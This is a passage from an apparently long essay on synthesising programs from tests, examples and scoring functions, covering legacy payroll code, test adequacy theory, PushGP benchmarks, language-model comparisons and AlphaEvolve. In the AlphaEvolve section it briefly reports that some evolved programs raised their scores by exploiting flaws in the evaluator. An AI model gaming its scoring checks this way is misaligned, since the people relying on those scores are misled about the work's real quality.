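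That was a bug relative to the agent's own plan, so the first premise holds here without any person's purpose. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that an agent's self-chosen goals are always constrained by its implementation or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. This is true, but constraining a goal is not the same as choosing it, and an instruction to do what you want contains nothing about ants. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture, which would trace them back to human writing in a very general way but would not mean that any particular person intended the ant program.

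The fourth premise still holds because it covers only software for people. If an engineer repurposed the ant program to route deliveries, the engineer's purpose would determine whether it was any good, and the agent's satisfaction with it would be irrelevant.

When agents choose their own tasks, they more often do so inside someone else's organization. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models files based on public services, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plans. With open-ended instructions, agents produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent of runs, compared with 86.0 percent when the instructions named a task. In 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. Most of the models were small or already old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

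A result more important to the argument came when Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to look at the files and "see what needs doing". Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on an open problem in the files, such as a pending review or a gap in the data, in 87 percent of its runs. In 35 percent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. The agent chose what to work on but not the standard that made the work wrong, which in a real office would come from the staff and the people they serve.

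An agent with the same instruction in the payroll office might well find the half-hour, take it for a bug and remove it. Nobody would have asked for the change, but whether it was good or bad would still depend on what the company had agreed to pay.

### What an old program reveals

The middle conclusion fails wherever a machine can discover a purpose that nobody states. The company's records might be enough to show its purpose. If clerks have deducted the half-hour by hand after every Sunday holiday, the company evidently does not want to pay it. If someone once complained about not getting it and received back pay, the company probably does want to pay it. Either way, the standard comes from what people did, and nobody has to supply it for the new program.

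The old code may contain a lot of this evidence. In *AgentModernize*, Ahmed and Galib (2026) describe a translated telecom program that appeared to run correctly but had lost a fifteen-year-old exemption for suspended accounts. Their system uses language models to extract such rules before writing new code. One of its test cases blocks orders from suspended accounts but allows an order to disconnect. The purpose of this exception is easy to guess, since without it a suspended customer could not leave.

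The system recovered an impressive 92.3 percent of the rules in eight invented cases from telecoms and banking. That figure measures agreement with lists that a human expert had curated with AI help, so someone had already decided which rules counted. With the payroll program, extraction would presumably find the half-hour, but the company would still not know whether to keep it.

Requiring the new program to do exactly what the old one does could avoid the question. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) translates programs from COBOL, a language still common in banks and government, into Python. A solver then looks for any input on which the two versions differ. One example is a small tax program that uses one rate for incomes up to and including a threshold and a higher rate above it. A faulty translation applies the higher rate at the threshold too. For an income exactly at the threshold, 191,950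 dollars, the old program computes a tax of 46,068 dollars and the new one 61,424. Tests that don't include that exact income would miss the difference.

The example also shows the weakness of this standard. Blain calls the rates marginal, which normally means that a higher rate applies only to the part of the income above the threshold, but the old program applies it to the whole income. Someone who earns 47,150 dollars owes 5,658, and someone who earns one dollar more owes over 10,373. With real marginal rates, the translator's slip would make no difference, because an income equal to the threshold has no part above it. The example is deliberately simplified, but in a real case, a translation proven to match the old program would repeat the mistake.

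It can even be unclear what the old program does. Blain's solver compares mathematical models of the old program and its translation. With an earlier version of the system, Blain ran 49 original programs that others had written and the solver had proved equivalent to their translations. In 24 of them, at least one result differed from the model.

*When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026), a study of old PHP files from the website software WordPress, uses a different standard from Blain's. Its checks test for the documented behavior, even where the original file fails them. One original file could no longer extract the host name from a web address under a newer version of PHP. An automatic rewriting tool repaired this, and its version passed. Blain's standard would have counted the repair as an error. In Turner's terms, Blain gives the old code authority over the new, while the WordPress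 study gives that authority to the documentation, and nothing in the code itself determines which should have it.

Some faults are obvious even without knowing a program's purpose. *Wrap or Rewrite?* (2026) describes running a numerical library from 1989 alongside its modern rewrite and continuously comparing the two. The comparison exposed mistakes in the rewrite, but also a variable in the original that the program used before giving it a value. Such a variable can make the result depend on whatever happened to be in the computer's memory. Almost nobody wants that, so a default assumption is enough to identify the fault, but the half-hour is harder to judge because it is consistent.

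The simplest explanation of the old program's behavior may not show what its programmers intended. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) warns against relying on simplicity to infer what such agents want. A program with bugs raises a similar problem, since its behavior mixes what its programmers wanted with what they got wrong. They may have wanted to pay the half-hour and written the code correctly, or wanted to pay the normal amount and made a mistake, and the payslips would be the same either way.

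If the records don't settle the matter either, the middle conclusion holds for this rule, and someone has to answer a question. A yes or no would be enough, which is far less than a full specification. But it may not be clear whom to ask. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026), a study of one old system's replacement, reports that the people involved disagreed substantially about which requirements the system implemented. They are unlikely to agree more about what it ought to do. The finance director and an employee hired in 1993 may want different things from the payroll program, and the fourth premise does not establish whose wishes take priority.

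Nobody may ever have had a view about holidays on Sundays, either. If so, there is no intent to discover, and somebody has to form one. Turner borrows a phrase from Wittgenstein to describe when a theory of what clients want is "hardened into a rule" for the software. Here the payroll manager might decide the rule, perhaps after calling a lawyer. A single test case could then record the decision by specifying an employee hired in 1994, a holiday on a Sunday and the pay due.

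## How little a finite set of tests settles

A test case for an employee hired in 1994 specifies what the payroll program must do for that employee on the holiday tested, but it may specify nothing about anyone else.

A function that accepts two bytes and returns one has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs, because a byte has 256 possible values. Each input could have any of 256 outputs. A hundred tests fix the outputs for 100 inputs and leave the other 65,436 free. The number of functions that pass is therefore 256 to the power 65,436, which has more than 157,000 digits.

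For any untested input, these functions are split equally among the 256 possible outputs. Someone who picked a passing function at random could expect it to get about 256 of the 65,436 untested inputs right, the same proportion as without any tests. Even after 65,535 tests, the output for the last input could still be any of the 256 values.

The extreme case is a lookup table, a program that stores each test input with its required answer and returns something arbitrary for every other input. For `leap`, it would store the answers for 2023, 2024, 2000 and 1900 and might return "no" for every other year. That would be right about three years in four, but only because most years are not leap years. Such a table can pass any suite without contradictions, so the set *P* of passing programs always contains one, and a score based on the tests alone can't rank it below the program the person wanted.

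*Testing v. informal reasoning*, an essay by someone who spent seven and a half years designing and testing processors, disputes the claim that a test of one state reveals nothing about any other. The essay accepts this for an unknowable black box but not for real systems. One of its examples is Csmith, which finds compiler bugs by generating random programs. When engineers shrink a program that triggers one bug, they often run into several others nearby. That doesn't contradict the count, which covers all possible functions. People write compilers, and they usually handle similar inputs with the same lines of code. How much a test reveals about other inputs therefore depends on how the program was produced.

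### How likely a passing program is to be correct

*Automatic programming, an example*, a post from February 2012 or earlier on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, describes an evolutionary search that found a formula for the orbital periods of the planets. In an argument between two commenters on the post, one objected that a range of test cases is not an adequate specification and that a unit test can never show that a program is free of errors.

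The other replied with probabilities, using two sets that correspond to *A* and *P*. If the tests are correct, throwing out the programs that fail loses none of the correct ones, so their share among the rest goes up:

Pr(correct, given that it passes) = Pr(correct) / Pr(passes).

If one random program in 10¹⁰ is correct, and each of five tests removes 99 percent of the programs that passed the earlier tests, then "we have a decent chance at the end", the commenter wrote.

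The share of programs that pass all five tests is 0.01⁵, or one in 10¹⁰. The share of correct programs is the same, so every program that passes would be correct.

But this requires the fifth test to be as effective against programs that have already passed four as the first test was against random programs. If each of the last three tests removes only half of the remaining programs, then 0.01² × 0.5³ = 0.0000125 of all programs pass, and the chance that a survivor is correct is 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.0000125, or 8 in a million. It would take about 20 of these weaker tests to make correctness nearly certain. The commenter acknowledged that such effective tests may be hard to find, and that one can measure how many programs a test removes only after running it.

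Later tests often rule out fewer programs because the surviving programs exploit something the tests have in common. A thousand more tests like Svoboda's, all with the same filter, would not rule out a function that ignores the filter it receives.

Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SynGuar*, describe a real case in which a synthesizer had to find a program that picks out the first four words of a text and puts commas between them. The synthesizer could use a small language for manipulating text, and after each example the system calculated an upper limit on the number of programs that still fitted all the examples so far.

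| Examples so far | Programs that still fit, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 3 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 5 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 7 | 216 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 144 |
| 11 | 36 |
| 12 | 18 |

The second example eliminated all but about one program in 10²², while the fifth, ninth and tenth eliminated none. After two examples, the synthesizer returned a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because both texts happened to have two characters before the first separator. This program overfits, meaning it passes the given tests by relying on patterns that don't hold for other inputs. The synthesizer was still overfitting after nine examples.

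### How many random tests would be enough

Learning theory has a standard formula for the number of tests that is enough. Let *H* be the set of programs that the search could return, and draw *m* tests independently and at random from the same source as the inputs the program will meet later. The aim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any program in *H* that passes all the tests is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs. It is enough to have

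*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A program that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs passes one random test with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* tests with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such programs, so the probability that any of them passes all *m* tests is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this bound to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

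There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is 69.3. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives (69.3 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 7,400 tests. A hundred bits can hold roughly 12 characters, barely enough for `y mod 4 = 0`. Each additional bit adds 69 tests, so programs of 1,000 characters would require about 555,000. If *H* contains every function from two bytes to one, the result is 36 million tests, over 500 times the number of possible inputs. Trying every input would take far fewer tests, so the formula is useful only when something else has already narrowed down *H*.

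Wang and colleagues use the examples for some of that narrowing. With 18 programs left after 12 examples, ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.02, the formula requires 137 more examples, for a total of 149.

These numbers are sufficient, but fewer tests are often enough. The derivation treats every bad program as if its error rate were barely above the permitted limit, but many are wrong on most inputs and fail almost at once. Even a nearly correct program can fail quickly. The leap-year rule `y mod 4 = 0` is wrong in 3 years out of every 400, or 0.75 percent, which is within the permitted 1 percent, but a suite of 7,400 years drawn evenly from the calendar's 400-year cycle would contain about 55 that expose the error.

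Small test suites sometimes work. Wang and colleagues ran two synthesizers with and without their method for calculating how many examples to use. With at most ten examples per task, the first synthesizer found the correct program for 36 of 59 tasks, and the second for none of its 16. With the calculated number, which averaged 357 for the first and 197 for the second, the synthesizers found the correct program for 53 and 14 tasks, respectively.

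A more serious limitation is that ε measures how often the program will be wrong, not how much the errors matter. The program could fail on every input of some rare kind and still have an error rate below ε. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, used the same formula to calculate how many random tests to run before further ones will seldom reach new parts of the code. For their example, a program that classifies triangles by side length, the formula gives 199 tests when ε and δ are 0.1, whether the lengths range from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 100.

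The chance that three random lengths are all equal is 1 in 100 with the smaller range and 1 in 10,000 with the larger. A set of 199 tests therefore has an 86 percent chance of including an equilateral triangle with the smaller range and a 2 percent chance with the larger. Walkinshaw and colleagues describe a run with the smaller range in which test 112 was the first to execute the code for equilateral triangles. If one applied the formula to the program's answers instead, a version that got every equilateral triangle wrong would be well within the permitted error. A payroll program that left out the half-hour might be too, if few of the staff joined before 1995 and few holidays fall on a Sunday.

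### Search bias as a second specification

People and machines nevertheless generalize from far fewer examples than these. Yuan and Banzhaf (2022), in *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, gave six search methods 200 list-manipulation tasks with 100 examples each, then tested the resulting programs on 100 new examples. Ordinary genetic programming solved 65 tasks, and 57 of its solutions also passed all the new examples. The better of Yuan and Banzhaf's own two methods solved 141, of which 133 passed. Even the worst of the six had a success rate of 82 percent on the new examples. If these programs had been picked at random from all the functions that fit the original examples, practically none would have passed.

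The difference comes from search bias, a synthesizer's built-in preference among programs that pass the same tests. The searches could build programs only in a small language designed for lists, the same language Yuan and Banzhaf had used to generate the target programs. When two programs scored equally, their methods also favored the shorter one. Such choices narrow down the result as extra tests would, so they act as a second, unstated specification. The LessWrong commenter relied on one too, adding that the argument needs "a decent generator" of random programs, and the figure of one correct program in 10¹⁰ describes that generator rather than the tests.

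To compare different biases, suppose that `leap` has six new tests, which require the usual answers for the years 2020 to 2025:

- A search for the shortest program, using the building blocks from before, returns `y mod 4 = 0`.
- A language model that also sees the name `leap` almost certainly returns the full modern rule.
- A search whose grammar has comparisons and `or` but no `mod` can return `y = 2020 or y = 2024`, which is a lookup table again.

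All three programs pass the six tests, so passing doesn't show which one to use. A historian who works with the Julian calendar needs the shortest program, and anyone calculating dates in 2100 needs the language model's.

A grammar is the strictest kind of bias, since it excludes programs altogether. If few programs remain, a few tests can tell them apart. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) gives an example in which a person specifies the lines allowed in a program that checks whether an item is in a list. Four of the lines are optional and the rest are compulsory, which leaves 16 possible programs, and at most 15 well-chosen tests can single out the behavior of any one of them. If the right program isn't among the 16, no number of tests will help, but a person can read the grammar and see what it excludes.

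A preference for short programs works against lookup tables, though it rules out no program in advance. A hundred tests with one-byte answers contain 800 bits of answers. If those answers were random, the chance that any of the 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits would reproduce them all is at most 2¹⁰⁰ / 2⁸⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A program that short can pass only by capturing some regularity in the tests. *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (2021) gives a guarantee of this sort for synthesizers that keep their programs short relative to the target program. The permitted length may grow with the number of examples, but more slowly than that number, so a table that stores every example eventually becomes too long.

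The regularity may still not be the one the person had in mind. The rule evolved from the original four tests, `y > 1950 and y mod 4 = 0`, is shorter than the real calendar rule. In Yuan and Banzhaf's experiment, a form of hill climbing produced the shortest solutions on average but had the second-worst record on new examples, where 12 of its 80 solutions failed.

Which program is shortest also depends on the language. If the language has a built-in instruction for modern leap years, the full rule is shorter than `y mod 4 = 0`. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about scientific evidence in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and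 "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date.

Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only in our vocabulary, where the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colors, would have to mention the date to define "green". He concluded that we project "green" into the future because we have used that word, and others that pick out the same things, in so many earlier predictions.

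A language model's bias is closer to this habit than to a preference for short programs, which is why the model writes the full leap-year rule instead of the shorter `y mod 4 = 0`. The model can also use clues outside the tests, such as the function's name, so its bias is the most useful of the three for ordinary requests. It is also the hardest to inspect, because the preferences aren't listed as rules, and often the only way to discover them is to see what the model writes.

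### When a test suite is good enough

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but "never their absence". A function with only 65,536 inputs is an exception, since one can try them all, but few programs have so few inputs. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes how researchers in the 1970s looked for a criterion for choosing tests that would guarantee correctness. All suites that satisfied the criterion had to give the same verdict on a program, and for every error, at least one of those suites had to reveal it. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets both requirements.

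Bergadano and Gunetti explain that Budd and Angluin (1982) distinguished two meanings of correctness. In one, the tested program is compared with a correct program, and a suite is reliable if passing it implies that the two behave identically. A reliable suite with at most one test always exists. Any suite, even an empty one, will do if the program is correct, and a single test that exposes the mistake is enough if it is wrong. For the evolved `leap`, the year 2100 would be enough, but to choose that test somebody has to suspect that the program gets 2100 wrong.

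In the other, the tester has no correct program to compare against, only a set of alternatives that should include one. A suite is adequate if it distinguishes the tested program from every alternative that behaves differently. This is more practical, but someone has to choose the alternatives, and the judgment of adequacy is only as reliable as that choice. Bergadano and Gunetti note that most methods of learning from examples likewise require someone to specify the class of possible programs first.

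Learning from examples can also succeed without anyone being able to tell that it has. Gold (1967) studied a learner that receives examples one at a time and guesses the function after each. It learns a function "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. Suppose the function returns "no" for every whole number, or for every whole number except one. The learner can guess "always no" until it sees a "yes", and then guess that this number is the only exception. As long as every number eventually comes up, it will end up with the right answer. But if the answer is "always no", the learner can never rule out an exception among the numbers it hasn't seen.

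Testing has to stop at some point, so Bergadano and Gunetti use a stricter notion of Gold's, in which the learner must know after finitely many examples that its guess is correct. Zhu (2018), in *Software Testing as A Problem of Machine Learning*, presents the more encouraging theorem that a finite number of tests can determine whether a program is correct if the program and its specification both belong to a class that is learnable in the limit. The example with one exception suggests how both can be true. Any wrong program fails on some number, and testing that number exposes it, but nobody can say in advance how far the tests must go.

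Elaine Weyuker's 1983 proposal for judging test suites comes closest to the idea of writing only the tests. A tester runs a program on the test inputs, then gives the inputs and outputs to a procedure that infers programs from examples. The suite is adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to both the tested program and the specification. There is generally no way to decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Weyuker suggested comparing them on a further set of tests. Walkinshaw and colleagues point out that this is circular, because there is no reason to trust the second set more than the first.

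Fraser and Walkinshaw (2012), in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, illustrate the definition with a function that assigns people to weight categories by their body mass index (BMI). The function mistakenly starts "overweight" at 21 instead of 25. Five tests run every branch, and all pass because none of their BMIs (about 17.5, 20.8, 26.2, 31.1 and 43.0) falls between 21 and 25. Fraser and Walkinshaw argue that nobody could infer the function from those five tests, which fit any boundary between 20.8 and 26.2.

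A language model could probably infer the boundary of 25, at least from rows labeled with height, weight and category, because that boundary is standard and appears in many published texts. So the same five tests can be enough for one synthesizer and far too few for another. A company that kept its tests and threw away the code would have to recheck the tests whenever it changed synthesizers, even if nobody had edited them.

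## What has been built from examples and scoring functions

Researchers in genetic programming compare their systems on shared sets of small tasks. Helmuth and Spector (2015) published the first widely used set, PSB1, which contains 29 exercises for beginning programmers, each with inputs and required outputs. PushGP, a system that evolves programs in the language Push, initially solved 22 of them. By 2020 its best versions had solved 25, and the average share of successful runs had risen from 23% to 42%. Because the easier tasks left little room to measure further progress, Helmuth and Kelly (2021) published a second set, PSB2, with 25 harder tasks.

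PSB1 had also revealed a problem with yes-or-no questions like `leap`. For such tasks, quite different systems kept finding programs that passed the given examples but failed on new ones. Helmuth and Kelly attribute this to there being only two possible answers, which makes it easy for a program to be right for the wrong reasons. They included only one such task in PSB2.

### Twenty-five small tasks

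The tasks in PSB2 come from programming puzzles on the web and from college homework. One of them, Fuel Cost, takes a list of whole numbers, divides each by 3, rounds down, subtracts 2 and adds up the results. For 12, 20 and 100 this gives 2 + 4 + 31 = 37. In Python it takes one line inside the function:

```python
def fuel_cost(numbers):
    return sum(n // 3 - 2 for n in numbers)
```

The shortest solution PushGP found has nine instructions. Most of the other tasks are similar in size, such as turning "camel-case" into "camelCase" or finding the fewest coins that make up an amount. Scoring a game of bowling is one of the harder tasks.

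Each task has a few inputs that Helmuth and Kelly chose by hand, often because they are tricky, and a million random inputs, all paired with their correct outputs. A run receives 200 of these as training examples. A program counts as a solution only if it passes all 200 and another 2,000 that were not used in the search. PushGP had 1,000 programs in each generation and up to 300 generations, so a single run could execute programs 60 million times.

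PushGP solved 13 of the 25 tasks at least once in 100 runs using lexicase selection, which chooses parents by going through the tests one at a time. It solved Fuel Cost in 50 runs but Camel Case in only one, and averaged about 10 successful runs per task. It never solved Spin Words, which reverses every word of five or more letters. Down-sampled lexicase selection later raised the total to 17. It uses only a quarter of the examples in each generation, so the same number of program executions allows 1,200 generations instead of 300.

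These results are modest for so much computing, but they are much better evidence that tests can guide a search than Svoboda's `array_filter`, where about one random program in 8,000 was already correct. PushGP had 117 building blocks for Fuel Cost, so the chance of drawing a particular sequence of nine at random is roughly one in 117⁹, or one in 4 × 10¹⁸. This is only a rough estimate, because many sequences do the same job and PushGP uses some building blocks more often than others. But even if a billion sequences solved the problem, drawing 300,000 sequences at random would succeed in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, while PushGP succeeded in half of its runs.

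Besides the examples, Helmuth and Kelly gave the search data types chosen for each task and constants that seemed relevant. For Fizz Buzz, which replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz", the constants included all three words and the numbers 3 and 5. For a task about the length of tweets, they included the 140-character limit and the messages the program has to return. Someone who picks such constants has read the task description and passes part of it on to the search.

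### Where the right answers came from

Getting correct outputs for a million inputs requires something that can compute them. Helmuth and Kelly used their own reference implementation, so a correct program for every task existed before any search began. This is sensible for a benchmark, which is meant to compare synthesizers on problems with known answers. But people who want a new program don't have a correct one to generate examples with, and if they did, they would have little need to evolve another.

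Without it, someone has to work out 200 answers by hand and think of the tricky inputs. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) cites the work of producing such examples as one reason genetic programming was not ready for practical use.

An old program is the main exception. The payroll program from 1987 could produce a million payslips overnight for a search to use as examples. They would include the extra half-hour, whether or not the company owes it, wherever the random inputs combined an early hiring date with a holiday on a Sunday.

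### Examples and descriptions

Sobania and colleagues were the first to compare genetic programming with a language model on these tasks. They gave GitHub Copilot, then a new tool for completing code, a description of each task and counted the task as solved if any of the first ten or so suggestions was correct. Copilot solved 24 tasks in PSB1 and 15 in PSB2. Genetic programming had solved 25 and 17, counting every task that any published system of the relevant type had solved in at least one run. The totals are close, but Copilot worked from descriptions and genetic programming from examples, so they are weak evidence about which method makes better use of the same information.

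Hernandez and colleagues separated the two kinds of information by giving GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the examples, the description or both. The function was always named `my_func`, so its name didn't hint at the task. PushGP received only the examples and used down-sampled lexicase selection. Each system made 100 attempts per task, first with 200 examples and then with 50, and a task counted as solved if one attempt passed all the examples and 2,000 new ones. The last column in the table shows the average success rate over all 25 tasks.

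| System and information | Tasks solved, 200 examples | Tasks solved, 50 examples | Average success rate, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, examples | 15 | 14 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, description | 13 | 13 | 44% |
| GPT-4o, description and examples | 18 | 18 | 54% |

PushGP solved 17 tasks, more than GPT-4o with a description, but it solved four of them in only one run out of 100. GPT-4o with a description was far more dependable, succeeding on ten tasks in at least 99 attempts out of 100. On Fuel Cost, PushGP succeeded in 56 runs. GPT-4o succeeded twice when it saw only the examples, which were 200 lists of numbers with their answers, and every time when it had the two-sentence description.

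But a description alone was not always enough. Coin Sums asks for the number of pennies, nickels, dimes and quarters as four separate outputs. GPT-4o never solved it from the description or the examples alone, but solved it 76 times with both. It solved Mastermind, which also has more than one output, 0 times with the description alone and 80 times with both. Perhaps the description specified what to compute and the examples showed the order or form of the outputs.

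When the examples were cut to 50, PushGP's average success rate fell to roughly 15 percent. GPT-4o with examples alone solved one fewer task, but its average success rate rose slightly, from 23 to 26 percent. Its successes rose from 52 to 80 on Spin Words and from 9 to 34 on Middle Character. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that too many examples can dilute the relevant information for a language model. The smaller sets also contained a larger share of hand-chosen inputs, which may have made the rule easier to see. An evolutionary search, by contrast, can use an extra example to distinguish between programs.

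PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o did not, out of 23 that at least one of them solved, but this is weaker evidence for genetic programming than it looks. Neither system solved Vector Distance, which asks for the straight-line distance between two points. The formula is well known and Copilot had solved the task in 2021, so it seems unlikely that GPT-4o failed all 600 attempts because it lacked the formula. Something in the set-up, such as the precision required of decimal numbers, may have caused these failures and might explain some of GPT-4o's others. On the tweet task, where PushGP scored 56 and GPT-4o 11, PushGP's building blocks may well have included the exact messages, as they did in Helmuth and Kelly's version.

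PushGP could run over a million candidate programs on the examples before it returned one, while GPT-4o answered once without running anything. A coding agent can run its program on the examples, look at the failures and revise the code. GPT-4o has long been superseded, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2026.

The nearest recent comparison uses formal specifications instead of examples, and specialized search tools instead of genetic programming. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares such tools with LLMs, including on 433 specifications in a logic for stating rules about behavior over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The specialized tool produced a solution for 396, usually within seconds, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 229 in the better of two output formats. On three other kinds of task, the specialized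 tools were either better than GPT-5 or about as good. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem and got no feedback on its errors, and stronger models have since replaced it. Still, the result suggests that a dedicated search can be hard to beat when the specification is precise and covers every case.

### Evolution with a language model

The two methods can also work together. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a language model takes over the job of mutation, and selection works much as it does in genetic programming. One round goes as follows:

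1. The system takes some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt, along with a description of the problem.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. An evaluator, which is code that people supply, runs each new program and returns one or more scores.
4. The system stores the programs with their scores and chooses from them for the next round.

Keeping only the top scorers would soon fill the store with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can preserve variety by maintaining separate populations or by keeping programs that differ in features such as length.

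Many of Svoboda's randomly mutated programs did not run. A language model can identify a slow step in a program and replace it with a known algorithm. Far fewer of its candidates are useless, so the search can be much shorter. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports good results from "a few generations driven by frontier LLMs", whereas PushGP needed hundreds of generations for tasks that fit on one line.

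According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the user of AlphaEvolve writes a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluation function that the system cannot change. The initial program is usually a simple solution that works but is slow or otherwise poor. This is an important difference from Kay's proposal. PushGP starts from random code and has to find a correct program, while AlphaEvolve typically starts with one and tries to improve it.

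The kissing number is a good example of what an evaluator does. It is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, the answer is six. If the balls have radius 1 and the central one sits at the origin, the centers *c*₁ to *c*ₙ of the others must satisfy

|*c*ᵢ| = 2 for every *i*, and |*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ| ≥ 2 for every pair *i* ≠ *j*.

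An evaluator can check these conditions and return *n* if they hold or 0 if they don't. The same problem exists in any number of dimensions. In 11 dimensions AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, which was a record when Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025.

The experiment can be hard to set up even when the formula is short. Bäuerle and colleagues report that experts at Google DeepMind got better results when they had AlphaEvolve evolve a program that searches for arrangements within a time limit, and improve the starting points along with it, than when they asked for the arrangement directly. Finding such formulations took the experts many months. Later, 11 outside mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, using an assistant that drafted the three items from a description. The descriptions were often incomplete, so the drafts were too, and users tended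 to discover what they had left out by running the system. Some programs also raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the evaluator.

AlphaEvolve's other early results include a faster way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The school method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8. Splitting each 4 × 4 matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks and using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method, which works for complex numbers, takes 48. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent.

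It also improved Google's own software. One evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another result was a 23 percent speedup of a kernel, a small routine that runs constantly during the training of Google's Gemini models. This cut total training time by 1 percent.

Others soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. Successors from late 2026 design programs for quantum computers, which store information in quantum bits, or qubits. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (2026), Gu, Kemeny and colleagues had a model propose circuits, the sequences of operations the computer performs, for eight tasks. In seven of them, the model's designs used fewer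 qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, a particularly resource-intensive operation, than the best earlier designs. In the eighth, the model found a new design for a kind of division.

According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), people supplied plain-language descriptions and an automated evaluator. A news report by 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, gives the score as the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of qubits. One task ran for about 53 hours, and people did little beyond giving the initial instructions and occasionally asking the model to explore more widely.

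### When the score captures the purpose

The kissing number problem avoids the main problem with `leap`, because a mathematician who wants a good arrangement of balls doesn't need the program to work on other inputs. The program only has to run once, and the evaluator checks everything about the result that matters for the record. It doesn't matter if the code is ugly or useless in 12 dimensions. The mathematician would accept every program that earns a record score, so *P* contains nothing outside *A*.

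The matrix method must work on infinitely many inputs, but a finite check can verify it for all of them, by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication. Checking `leap` on particular years, however many, does not show that it is correct for every year.

A faster kernel is a less perfect case because it has to give the right results even on inputs that nobody tried. But the old kernel already defines the right results, within some tolerance for rounding, and a clock measures the speed. People want little else from a kernel. For a circuit on one of its chips, Google DeepMind also required verification that the modified design still computed the same function.

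When neither tests nor an old version will do, people can write a formal specification that covers every input. Google DeepMind did this for quantum programs too large for any existing computer to test. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of agents that write such programs and prove their correctness and resource use in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The best program for a basic arithmetic operation was 290 times better than the earlier one, and a simulation relevant to nuclear fusion improved 11-fold. The proofs cover every input, but they show only that a program meets its specification. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), the researchers wrote the specifications and chose the direction of the work.

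Even in these fields, the score usually leaves something out. Google DeepMind praises the data-center rule for being readable, which makes it easier to debug and predict. A rule that recovered slightly more resources but that no engineer could follow might have been a worse choice, though a score based only on recovered resources would have ranked it higher. Mathematicians often want to know why a result holds, and Bäuerle and colleagues note that automated systems frequently produce constructions that do little to explain this. These omissions matter less here because people can still use a better arrangement or a faster routine without understanding it.

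Evolution with language models needs an evaluator, so people have tried it mostly on problems where they could write one. These successes therefore don't show that it works only on such problems. Google DeepMind says the method is limited to problems whose solution is an algorithm that a machine can verify. That excludes many programs that users would have to try before judging them, and it includes others only if somebody can turn a vague purpose into a score.

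The quantum circuits show how much a detail of that score can matter. Gu and colleagues' evaluator runs each circuit on a sample of inputs, and for some tasks it allows a small share of wrong answers. Gu and colleagues explain that a design can then leave out parts that only rare inputs need, and so use fewer gates and qubits. This is legitimate for these tasks because the people who set the limit had decided to accept the errors. A payroll evaluator with a similar allowance could give a program a better score for leaving out the Sunday half-hour.

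## Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong or unwanted

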